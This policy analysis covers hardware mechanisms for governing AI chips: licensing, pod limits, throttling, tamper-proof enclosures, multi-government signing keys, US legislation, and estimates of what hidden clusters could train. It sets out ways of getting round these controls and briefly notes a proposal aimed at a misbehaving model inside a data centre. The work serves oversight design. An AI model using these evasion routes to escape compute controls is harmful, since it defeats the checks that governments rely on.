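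*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a version that would be harder to defeat. Designers would scatter thousands of tiny circuits across the chip and give each one a small but essential job, such as part of an addition. Each circuit generates a random number and works only after it receives a signed licence for that number. The licence gives the circuit an allowance of use, which returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. To use the chip without permission, someone would have to disable most of the circuits without disrupting the jobs they do. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

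Failing closed can also stop lawful work. If a storm cuts a hospital's connection to the regulator, its chips could run out of allowance and stop working. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, and delivering renewals by satellite or on physical storage devices in an emergency. A 2024 RAND report by Gabriel Kulp and others describes a gentler version, which would reduce an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance.

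### What a licence holder can still do

Suppose a licence allows each H100 to perform 10^21 operations. At about 10^15 operations per second, it lasts

10^21 / 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

If the chip runs at 40% of full speed, the licence lasts about 29 days. An H100 can do nearly twice as many operations per second in a less precise 8-bit format, so the licence also has to specify what counts as an operation.

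Now suppose the regulator renews every licence on Monday morning, learns on Monday afternoon that the company is doing something dangerous, and refuses all further renewals. The company can still use almost the whole allowance:

| Chips | Operations left | Time left at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^24 | 11.6 days |
| 10,000 | 10^25 | 11.6 days |
| 100,000 | 10^26 | 11.6 days |

With only 1,000 chips, the company could train a model at the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It could also use the time to run a dangerous model it had already finished, or copy the model's weights to chips without a licensing mechanism.

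Smaller licences would reduce this risk. To keep the total unused allowance of 100,000 chips from exceeding 10^24 operations, the regulator would have to limit each licence to 10^19 operations, which a chip would use up in less than three hours. Computers could handle such frequent renewals, but if licences renew automatically until an official objects, the plan again depends on someone detecting the danger. The regulator could instead allow automatic renewal only within a period it has already approved, and require new evidence of safety before the next period begins.

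Owners might also save licences for later. In Petrie's firmware design, a company with two unused licences per chip, on top of the current one, could keep running its chips for almost five weeks. He suggests that regulators issue more licences only after the chip gives signed proof that it has used its earlier ones.

RAND's gentler version has a different weakness, because it might not stop a very large company from training models. A limit of 1% of normal performance would make a small company's chips almost useless for training, but 100,000 H100s at that limit can still do as much arithmetic as 1,000 at full speed, and could reach 10^24 operations in 11.6 days.

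### Chips that connect quickly only to a small group

Another idea from the RAND report is the fixed set, in which the manufacturer authorises each chip to communicate quickly only with the others in its group, or pod. It resembles the 128-chip group that Scher and Thiergart described. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the chips test themselves and stop working if someone alters their firmware or adds another chip. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets among possible conditions for exporting chips.

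A slow connection hinders training much more than running a model. As a simplified example, suppose several pods each have a copy of a model with 20 billion parameters and train it on different text. After every step, each pod has to send the others about 40 gigabytes (GB) of adjustments. An H100's fast links carry 900 GB per second, so sending them would take less than a twentieth of a second. If the whole pod shares an outside connection of 1 GB per second, it would take 40 seconds. With five seconds of calculation per step, the chips would be idle almost 90% of the time. Someone chatting with a finished model receives perhaps a few hundred bytes of text per second, so the same connection could serve more than a million people.

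A bandwidth limit has to specify whether it applies to each chip or to the whole pod. Ansari describes an idea, which began with a US Commerce Department request for comment, to restrict communication between chips to less than 1 GB per second outside an approved pod. If each chip had its own 1 GB per second connection, a pod of 128 chips could divide up the adjustments and send them in about a third of a second.

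Developers can also train with less communication between pods. If the pods exchanged adjustments only once every 500 steps, each 40-second wait would follow about 42 minutes of calculation, and the chips would sit idle less than 2% of the time. The model might be somewhat worse, but Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody has published a calculation of the bandwidth limit that would block frontier training but allow other scientific computing.

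A single pod can also do a lot of training on its own. At full speed, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 operations in about 90 days, while 16 would take almost two years. Planners therefore have to choose a pod size that fits their training limit and shrink the pods as chips get faster.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on how many connections each chip may have. Each chip checks the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and a regulator can change the cap by sending a signed message. This makes it easier to replace broken chips, a frequent job in large clusters. But an official who raises the cap for a project that seems safe could make a dangerous training run possible.

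### Slower chips

A manufacturer can also limit the speed of the chip itself. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American export rules for China. The H20 does 16-bit arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory. How fast a language model runs often depends more on reading its parameters from memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 is much better suited to running models than to training them. This kind of limit needs no regulator once the chip exists, but a buyer with enough money can use about seven H20s in place of each H100.

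*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that permanent limits aren't useful where people want to run frontier models. It proposes chips that normally run at full speed and slow down only when necessary. The main threat it considers is a powerful model that misbehaves inside the data centre, whereas most earlier proposals were meant to stop people who shouldn't have the chips. This approach would avoid much of the performance loss from a permanent cap, but a person or an automatic system would have to recognise when to slow the chips.

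### Shutting chips down remotely

Petrie rejects the idea of shutting down distant chips by sending an "off" command, because there is no reliable way to reach chips in unknown locations that have physical shielding and no internet connection. Such a command fails open, meaning that a chip keeps running if it never receives the command, so a thief could defeat it by unplugging the network cable. Someone also has to notice the danger before sending the command.

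Withholding a licence solves the delivery problem, because the chip stops when no message arrives. Regulators could also make renewal depend on a location check. A chip would then stop unless the check showed it was in an approved country, so the check would prevent use elsewhere instead of only reporting the chip's location.

The people who control the licensing keys would have a lot of power. Anyone who stole the keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must cooperate to use a key.

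### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A simple licence controls how much a chip runs, but it can't distinguish training a forbidden model from answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2024) proposed a system that could. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the checks without permanently destroying the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

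*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives the most detailed design. The design's main parts are a guarantee processor, which checks the work, and a secure enclosure, which protects the checks.

The guarantee processor is a small computer beside or inside the AI chip. In the version Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it. It checks the chip's work against the rules and can sign a certificate that the work complied or stop the chip. Developers can show the certificate to a regulator without revealing their model or data. The processor could also repeat a small random sample of the calculations to check that the AI chip did what its owner declared. Petrie and Aarne would publish the design so that other countries could look for hidden weaknesses. They think the network card is the most promising place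 for outside engineers to put the processor, because data centres can replace the card and it handles traffic between chips.

The secure enclosure might surround one chip, a tray of them or a whole rack. A mesh of fine conducting wire in its walls would change its electrical properties if someone cut or drilled through it. If regulators only want to verify past work, the enclosure just has to leave evidence of the break for an inspector to find. To guarantee against later misuse, the enclosure has to disable the chip immediately, for example by releasing a surge of stored electricity. A battery would keep the sensors working when the power was off.

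Modern AI chips can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls to cool them without giving an attacker a way in. A large enclosure that holds many chips is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around each one, but a successful break-in exposes more chips. Technicians couldn't open it to replace a broken chip, so the manufacturer might include spares.

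### Counting operations across many chips

In a large training run, each chip does only a small share of the work, so a limit on the whole run requires a shared count. Petrie and Aarne propose this method:

1. The operator turns every chip off and on again to erase any stored data.
2. Each guarantee processor gives its chip a new identity for the session and sets that chip's count to zero.
3. When a chip sends data, its guarantee processor attaches a list of every chip that may have contributed to the data and how many operations each had performed.
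4. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher count.

A single running total of operations would count some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000. A list with separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up only about 30 megabytes.

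A company could try to cheat by splitting a forbidden run into several smaller ones and entering the results of each as "training data" for the next. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could confirm where outside data came from, or the system could refuse data less than a few months old. They estimate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 this way would take at least 30 months.

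A signed certificate attached to a model's outputs could also include the list, so a distilled model's count would include the larger model's count if the system covered both clusters. The count can miss work that a chip does without sending a result, such as failed attempts to write synthetic training text.

### Who can change the rules

The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough authorised parties have signed them. Suppose five governments each have a key and any change requires four signatures. The processor checks that at least four of the signatures are genuine and come from different governments. If only three governments sign, the old rules stay in force.

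This prevents one government from secretly loosening a limit, but it lets two governments block a stricter limit after better training methods have made the old one unsafe. Petrie and Aarne note that different kinds of change could require different numbers of signatures, so planners worried about undetected danger could require four signatures to raise a limit but only two to lower it. Two governments could then cripple everyone else's chips, so the others would probably want a guaranteed minimum level of use. Petrie and Aarne warn that if the version of the rules that guarantees this minimum had a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the chip owners' cooperation.

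Owners also have a reason not to install stricter rules. Offline licensing can force them to update if each new licence works only with a recent version of the rules. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

Governments would also have to trust the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that an international body set a common standard and oversee production. If two rival blocs couldn't agree on a design, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two gave different outputs. In the paper's example, this raises the added cost from 5% to 10%. That could be a reasonable price for a limit that both sides trust, though a fault in either processor could stop lawful work.

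### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | What it stops | What it lets through | Does it fit existing chips? | What happens if contact is lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | All use, or nearly all, once the allowance runs out | Any use before then, including forbidden training | Possibly, through firmware | The chip stops or slows down (fails closed) |
| Fixed set | Training that needs fast links between pods | Work that fits in one pod, and training that communicates rarely | Not as a limit inside the chip | The limit stays (fails closed) |
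| Permanent speed cap | Fast training on a few chips | Slower training, or training on more chips | No, the manufacturer has to build it in | The limit stays (fails closed) |
| "Off" command | Use of any chip that receives it | Use of chips that nobody can reach | Possibly, through firmware | The chip keeps running (fails open) |
| Flexible guarantees | Work that breaks the current rules | Work that the rules or the count miss | Perhaps, with added parts | The old rules stay, and the chip stops if it needs a licence (fails closed) |

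Fixed sets have an advantage over offline licensing in a plan that has to work when nobody notices danger, because they don't require anyone to decide whether to renew a licence. Licences are better at stopping a run that is spread across many sites, since every chip needs one wherever it is. A plan could use both, so that chips whose licences were renewed by mistake would still be limited to small groups.

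### What exists by late 2026

Most preventive mechanisms for AI chips are still only proposals. Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms in April 2026 and found that most of those ready for use provide monitoring or administrative control. Off-switches and operation counters inside chips still needed research and development, and restrictions on connections between chips were speculative. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* repeated the finding that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals.

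| Component | State of development |
|---|---|
| Start-up checks that reject unsigned firmware | Part of Nvidia's H100 |
| Licences that unlock extra features | Sold by Intel for some of its ordinary processors |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for small security processors, not AI chips |
| Guarantee processor | A prototype that measures power use |
| Offline licensing for AI chips | On paper |
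| Fixed sets enforced by the chips | On paper |
| Operation counts shared across many chips | On paper |
| Rules that several governments must sign | On paper for AI chips |

Offline licensing is more plausible than a wholly new invention because some of its components already exist. The H100 already rejects unsigned or outdated firmware, and it can count its own operations. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a basic firmware version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one about six. But he couldn't tell from public documents how much secure memory the H100 had left for recording used licences. The chip's existing counters are also a poor basis for enforcement because Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults and owners can access them through the firmware.

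A manufacturer can undo a chip's limits by mistake. In 2021, Nvidia released a graphics card that slowed down when used to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, the company accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. Petrie warns that a single flawed but properly signed version of the licensing firmware could have a similar effect, because owners who hadn't installed a newer version could keep using the flawed one indefinitely.

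A fully integrated system would take much longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexible guarantees to all leading chip designs might take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would replace the older ones at the frontier between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing chips could be faster. Petrie and Aarne think an outside project costing $10–100 million could produce a working system, which data centres might deploy within two to four years if it proved easy to integrate.

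Petrie recommends starting with firmware while engineers develop more secure hardware. Both could use the same licence files and approval process, so regulators could begin issuing licences before the new chips were ready.

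## What chip limits leave uncovered

A chip that needs a licence stops working when the licence runs out, even if no official is watching, as long as its licensing mechanism is intact. A transition plan can rely on this only if nearly all the chips that could produce a dangerous system have the mechanism, and if the mechanism restricts the work that is actually dangerous.

### Chips already sold

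Apart from deliberately slowed models such as the H20, the AI chips now in use have no built-in preventive limit. Manufacturers can't easily add one without the owner's help. An owner can decline to install new firmware, and Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers may find an added part easier to separate from the chip than a built-in one.

New chips with strong limits are also years away. In 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated in *Secure, Governable Chips* that mechanisms able to resist capable states would take two to five years. MIRI thought in 2025 that there had been little progress since. Petrie and Aarne's 2025 estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is longer because it includes the time until older chips stop being useful at the frontier.

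IFP proposes a three-year, $30 million public research programme to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to turn it into a product. If the programme began in January 2027 and manufacturers waited for its results, restricted chips would replace unrestricted ones at the frontier between autumn 2033 and late 2037. Manufacturers could start sooner, but Petrie and Aarne's original goal of large-scale deployment by 2027 now looks unachievable.

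Suppose that every new chip has a limit from some date onwards. Let U be the number of unrestricted chips on that date, d the share of them that owners scrap each year, and g the yearly growth factor of the world's total computing capacity. After t years,

unrestricted chips left = U × (1 − d)^t

their share of the total = ((1 − d) / g)^t

The table uses made-up but plausible values: 20 million H100-equivalents at the start, with owners scrapping 10% of what remains each year.

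| Years after the rule starts | Unrestricted chips left | Share if total capacity doubles yearly | Share if total capacity stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 million | 45% | 90% |
| 3 | 14.6 million | 9% | 73% |
| 5 | 11.8 million | 1.8% | 59% |
| 8 | 8.6 million | 0.2% | 43% |

Unrestricted chips fall below half of total capacity within a year if capacity doubles every year, but they remain the majority for more than six years if a treaty stops the growth. Petrie and Aarne's estimate assumes rapid growth, and they say a slowdown would lengthen it. A plan that freezes chip production would therefore have to account for unrestricted chips for much longer.

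The unrestricted share of chips matters in a race. If it is 1.8% of the total, lawful projects can use about 50 times as much computation as all the owners of unrestricted chips combined. But if a system becomes dangerous at some fixed amount of computation, buying more restricted chips doesn't make that amount harder for a covert project to reach. A thousand H100s running at 40% of full speed can perform 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. After five years, a covert project would need only one in every 11,800 of the remaining unrestricted chips to match that.

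Better training methods make the old chips more dangerous even as their number falls. At the threefold yearly rate, training a model to a given capability takes 1/243 as much computation after five years. The 11.8 million chips left could then do about 143 times as many of these training runs as the original 20 million could at the start.

Delay also makes the problem larger. If manufacturers need two more years and capacity keeps doubling, the unrestricted stock grows from 20 million to about 80 million before the rule starts. Governments could buy old chips back or move them into monitored data centres. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body register every AI chip that lacks the mechanism. These measures all depend on inspectors finding the chips, including those whose owners haven't been traced.

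### Chips made outside the scheme

A rule for American chip designers doesn't bind manufacturers in other countries. Chinese companies such as Huawei already make AI chips, and Chinese customers have more reason to buy them if American chips come with limits that the US government controls.

The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, aims to slow this production by pressing allies to stop supplying China with advanced chipmaking equipment. That might delay China, but it would not give anyone a way to put limits into the chips China does make.

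Aarne and Petrie would register chip factories, oversee production and rely on intelligence agencies to look for cheating. Production needs oversight because someone at a factory could divert chips before workers add the guarantee processor. Designers could make this harder by putting the processor on the main chip, so the factory makes both at once.

Consumer graphics cards would probably be exempt. Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but they don't expect this to stop the scheme from governing the most powerful models. They may be right about those models, but better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous model, bringing it closer to what exempt hardware can provide.

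### Breaking the protections

Someone with a chip in their own building can spend months trying to defeat its protections. Security researchers have already broken protections in processors that data centres use, including some meant to keep customers' data secret from whoever runs the machine.

Aarne and Petrie expect many existing commercial designs to be too weak for a treaty. Chip companies rush their products to market, usually plan for less determined attackers than a hostile state, and sell to customers who can't easily judge security. Physical defences are especially worrying because engineers can sometimes prove software correct but have no comparable method for an enclosure.

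If an enclosure only leaves evidence of tampering, an opened chip may keep working until inspectors examine it. They don't have to examine every chip, though. Suppose a company opens 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors examine 300 at random. The chance that they miss every opened chip is about 0.99^300, or 5%.

This could deter a company that wants to keep appearing compliant, but it wouldn't stop a government that expels the inspectors and opens its chips the next day. It is also weak if inspectors visit once a year, because a company can finish a 29-day training run long before the next visit.

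An enclosure that erases the secret keys and disables the chip during a break-in doesn't need an inspector to visit. That makes it the better choice for a plan that can't rely on anyone noticing a breach, but false alarms will be expensive. If the sensors wrongly disable one chip in 1,000 each year, the owner of 100,000 chips loses 100 a year, worth about $3 million at 2025 H100 prices.

An attacker who finds a way past the sensors triggers no response. A government with plenty of chips could ruin hundreds while its engineers learned to open one safely, and could then open every chip of that design. Other governments would need their own engineers to keep attacking the design to find its faults first.

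### Training across many small sites

Limits that apply to a building or a group of chips can fail when developers divide the work. At 40% of full speed, the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could perform

16 × (10^15) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

in 90 days. Twenty such sites could together reach 10^24 FLOP in that time. If slow connections halved their efficiency, it would take 40 sites with 640 chips, which would cost about $20 million. The run would break the treaty, but inspectors would have no reason to visit any one of the sites.

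Memory wouldn't prevent this. A model with 20 billion parameters needs roughly 320 gigabytes of chip memory during ordinary training, and 16 H100s have 1,280. The connections are a bigger obstacle, but developers have already trained models half as large over ordinary internet links.

A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 4,000 such sites, and somebody would probably notice them or talk. Dividing a run therefore mostly threatens low limits, the ones that give a plan a useful margin.

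Offline licensing handles this gap better than restricting connections does, but the regulator still has to know which licences are being used for the same run. Petrie and Aarne's shared count of operations would provide that information, but it has only been proposed, not built.

Location checks can miss remote use, because a chip can stay in its approved building while someone in another country uses it over the internet. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, says that some Chinese companies rent computing power from overseas data centres in this way. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, overseas data centres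 that serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to obtain licences. These rules depend on data centres knowing who their customers are.

### Running models that already exist

Most limits on training deliberately let people run finished models, since that is how people benefit from them. Suppose eight H100s can run 50 copies of a model that does AI research. A pod of 128 H100s could run 800 copies. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 3,500 people with full-time jobs. If they found a much better training method, none of the work that led to it would have counted toward the training limit.

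Running a model and training it have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, generating the model's attempts at tasks can take most of the computation, and separate pods can do this work. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes of text, so a connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry 25,000 attempts a second to the pod that does the training. Sending an updated model with 20 billion parameters back over the same connection takes about 40 seconds, but the developer doesn't need to do that after every step. A connection too slow for ordinary training across pods to be practical might therefore hardly affect reinforcement learning.

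Offline licensing covers all use of a chip, including running models, and flexible guarantees could restrict chips to approved models, but somebody has to decide which models to approve. If officials underestimate a model's research ability and approve it, the chips will run it like any other approved model.

### What Congress is considering

The American chip legislation closest to passing in late 2026 is mainly about smuggling. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A House committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. By 11 November, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Trump administration hadn't endorsed any of the three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

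Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, that the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed in early December to keep all three in the final package. Congress had yet to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act aims to block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

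The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The House committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the department up to a year to act and accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. A company might therefore comply without changing the chip. Rehman, a blogger with no legal experience, also objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a smuggler who knows the date could prepare for them.

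The Act has two larger omissions for a plan concerned with undetected danger. It applies to chips abroad, so an American company could use its chips at home without any mechanism. It also covers a chip's location, which reveals little about what the chip is doing.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, might help investigators more. It would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the time of that report, the Senate had passed the bill but the House had not yet voted on it.

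### Tracking without a shut-off

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether chip tracking is possible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, adds that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't confirm his account.

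Nvidia has software that can help locate its chips. In 2025, the company described it as an optional service that customers install themselves. It said the software can read data from a chip but can't change how the chip works. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the tool, now named Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips, which would be about 0.5% of the 20 million assumed above. Nvidia hasn't disclosed penalties for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

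Nvidia has objected much more strongly to any mechanism that could stop a chip. Its August 2025 article *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in shut-off would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Nvidia's chips are also used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The article compares a shut-off to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

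The company's main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, which encrypted messages but gave the American government a way to read them. A researcher found a major flaw in the chip the following year. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, which opposes the Chip Security Act's mechanisms on similar grounds, notes that only one commercial phone ever included it.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but the risk is real. If an attacker blocked licence renewals for 100,000 chips for a week, the owners would lose about $50 million of computing time at $3 per chip-hour, and their customers might lose much more. An attacker who wanted to do damage might prefer this to stealing licences.

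The objection is weaker against a published mechanism that applies only to the largest AI chips. Owners would know when their licences expired, and most scanners and games consoles would be unaffected. Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would also reduce the harm from a mistake or an attack.

Distrust can reduce chip sales even if the chips have no remote shut-off. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had a back door. In April 2026, China's commerce ministry warned that the American export bills could disrupt supply chains and promised to protect Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *China says US export bills risk disrupting chip supply chains*. In November, China's foreign ministry called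 the new licensing rule for overseas data centres "economic coercion".

Those statements concern American trade restrictions, so they don't settle how China would respond to a mechanism it had helped design. China seems very unlikely to accept one that only Washington controlled.

### Who holds the signing keys

If the manufacturer holds the only signing key for licences, its own government can pressure it. If one government holds the key, every foreign buyer depends on that government's goodwill. Sharing control among several holders makes abuse harder, but it also gives more people a chance to block renewals.

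Suppose there are five keys. Each has a 10% chance of falling into a thief's hands, each holder has a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign, and all these events are independent. The risks then depend on how many signatures a licence needs:

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief gets enough keys | Chance that too few holders sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
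| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three signatures balances the risk that missing signatures will stop the chips against the risk that stolen keys will let them run without limit. A planner who worries most about undetected danger might require four, because they would rather have the chips stop than run without limit. Hospitals and other chip owners would prefer a lower number.

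In practice, key holders aren't independent. If three of the five are close allies, one political decision could lead all three to sign or all three to refuse. If all five keep their keys in the same kind of device, one flaw could expose every key. Planners should therefore choose holders with different interests and different equipment, even if those holders take longer to agree.

Sharing keys doesn't help if the mechanism has a hidden weakness, so Aarne and Petrie, like IFP, want the designs to be open to inspection. Open designs may still not satisfy a suspicious government. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, even though people could study their designs. They suggest that rival countries design the mechanism together and justify each choice, which would make a deliberate flaw harder to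 slip in.

Rival blocs that can't work together could each make an enclosure and put one inside the other. Or each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't use this second approach for the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the processor and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

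Buyers also need to know that the factory built the design they inspected. So even a limit that works without inspectors in the data centre would need inspectors at the factory, though there are far fewer advanced chip factories than data centres.

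## Working out what unseen computing power could do

Inspectors at a chip factory can track the chips it makes from now on, but not those somebody has already bought and hidden. The owner of hidden chips can also get around the other limits by not applying for a licence, training models without anyone measuring the runs, and using chips that have no built-in restrictions. Planners therefore have to estimate how much computing power could stay outside the system, and what its owner could do before anyone intervened.

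### Three problems for enforcers

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten divide enforcement into three problems: preventing misuse of monitored chips, preventing people from getting new chips outside the system, and finding chips that are already hidden.

As a last resort, overseers could cut the power to buildings that house monitored chips, and they could halt production of new chips at the few factories able to make them. But they can't cut the power to chips they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training needs less computation. The eight proposals they compare pay more attention to the misuse of monitored chips than to hidden chips.

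If governments could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when a treaty began. However, anyone who wanted to hide chips would know about the treaty in advance and could hide them before it began. Scher and colleagues want countries to be monitoring their own clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect. They also think smugglers have probably already taken 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China.

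### How small a site investigators can find

If nobody is trying to hide a data centre, investigators can mostly find it down to a size of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The main clue is cooling. A site that size turns about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity into heat, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so a row of them stands out in satellite images. Smaller sites look more ordinary:

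| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Estimated data centres worldwide using more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Its electricity use doesn't reveal it either, because millions of ordinary businesses use about as much.

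Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's test of a program that identifies data centres. The program found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which used 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between those two sizes, so the program's limit could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents. Intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites with unpublished methods.

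Owners who want to hide a site can also weaken the signs investigators look for. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal. They call this range very uncertain because they didn't study concealment in depth. They also didn't consider legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

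Scher and colleagues are a little more optimistic. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, aren't sure about 1,000, and think the search becomes quite difficult below 100. In 2025, they thought large secret government sites probably didn't exist yet. But a state could split a run between smaller sites, and Scher and Thiergart think it could probably hide 20 clusters of 5,000 chips each. They point out that a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more than using one site.

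### Chips with known and unknown owners

Investigators can also start from the number of chips that factories have made. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

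That bound holds only if the known owners aren't hiding anything. Knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. The catalogue includes only large sites that researchers could confirm from public sources, so governments could certainly locate more.

A million chips is also far more than a covert project would need. A cluster of 10,000 chips is about 0.05% of the total, so chip records alone could rule out a hidden one only if they accounted for at least 99.95% of all chips. To rule out a cluster of 1,000, they would have to account for 99.995%.

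### What a hidden cluster could train

A planner can estimate the danger from a hidden cluster by multiplying three numbers:

computation = number of chips × operations per chip per day × days before someone stops the project

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and run at 50% of their top speed, so an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day. The table applies this speed to clusters of different sizes.

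| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Computation in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

Scher and colleagues describe these assumptions as realistic but optimistic. At 40% of the H100's 16-bit speed, every run would take about two and a half times as long. A real project would also need time for experiments and failed runs.

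Even so, a low training limit gives little protection against a hidden cluster. With 1,000 chips, possibly too few for satellites to notice, a project could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. With 10,000, it would take little more than a day. Lowering the limit to 10^23 would restrict lawful developers further but wouldn't slow the covert project. Safety would then depend on how well governments tracked chips and how much computation a dangerous model needs. A project with 10,000 hidden chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months, but it would need 32 years to reach 10^28 with today's methods.

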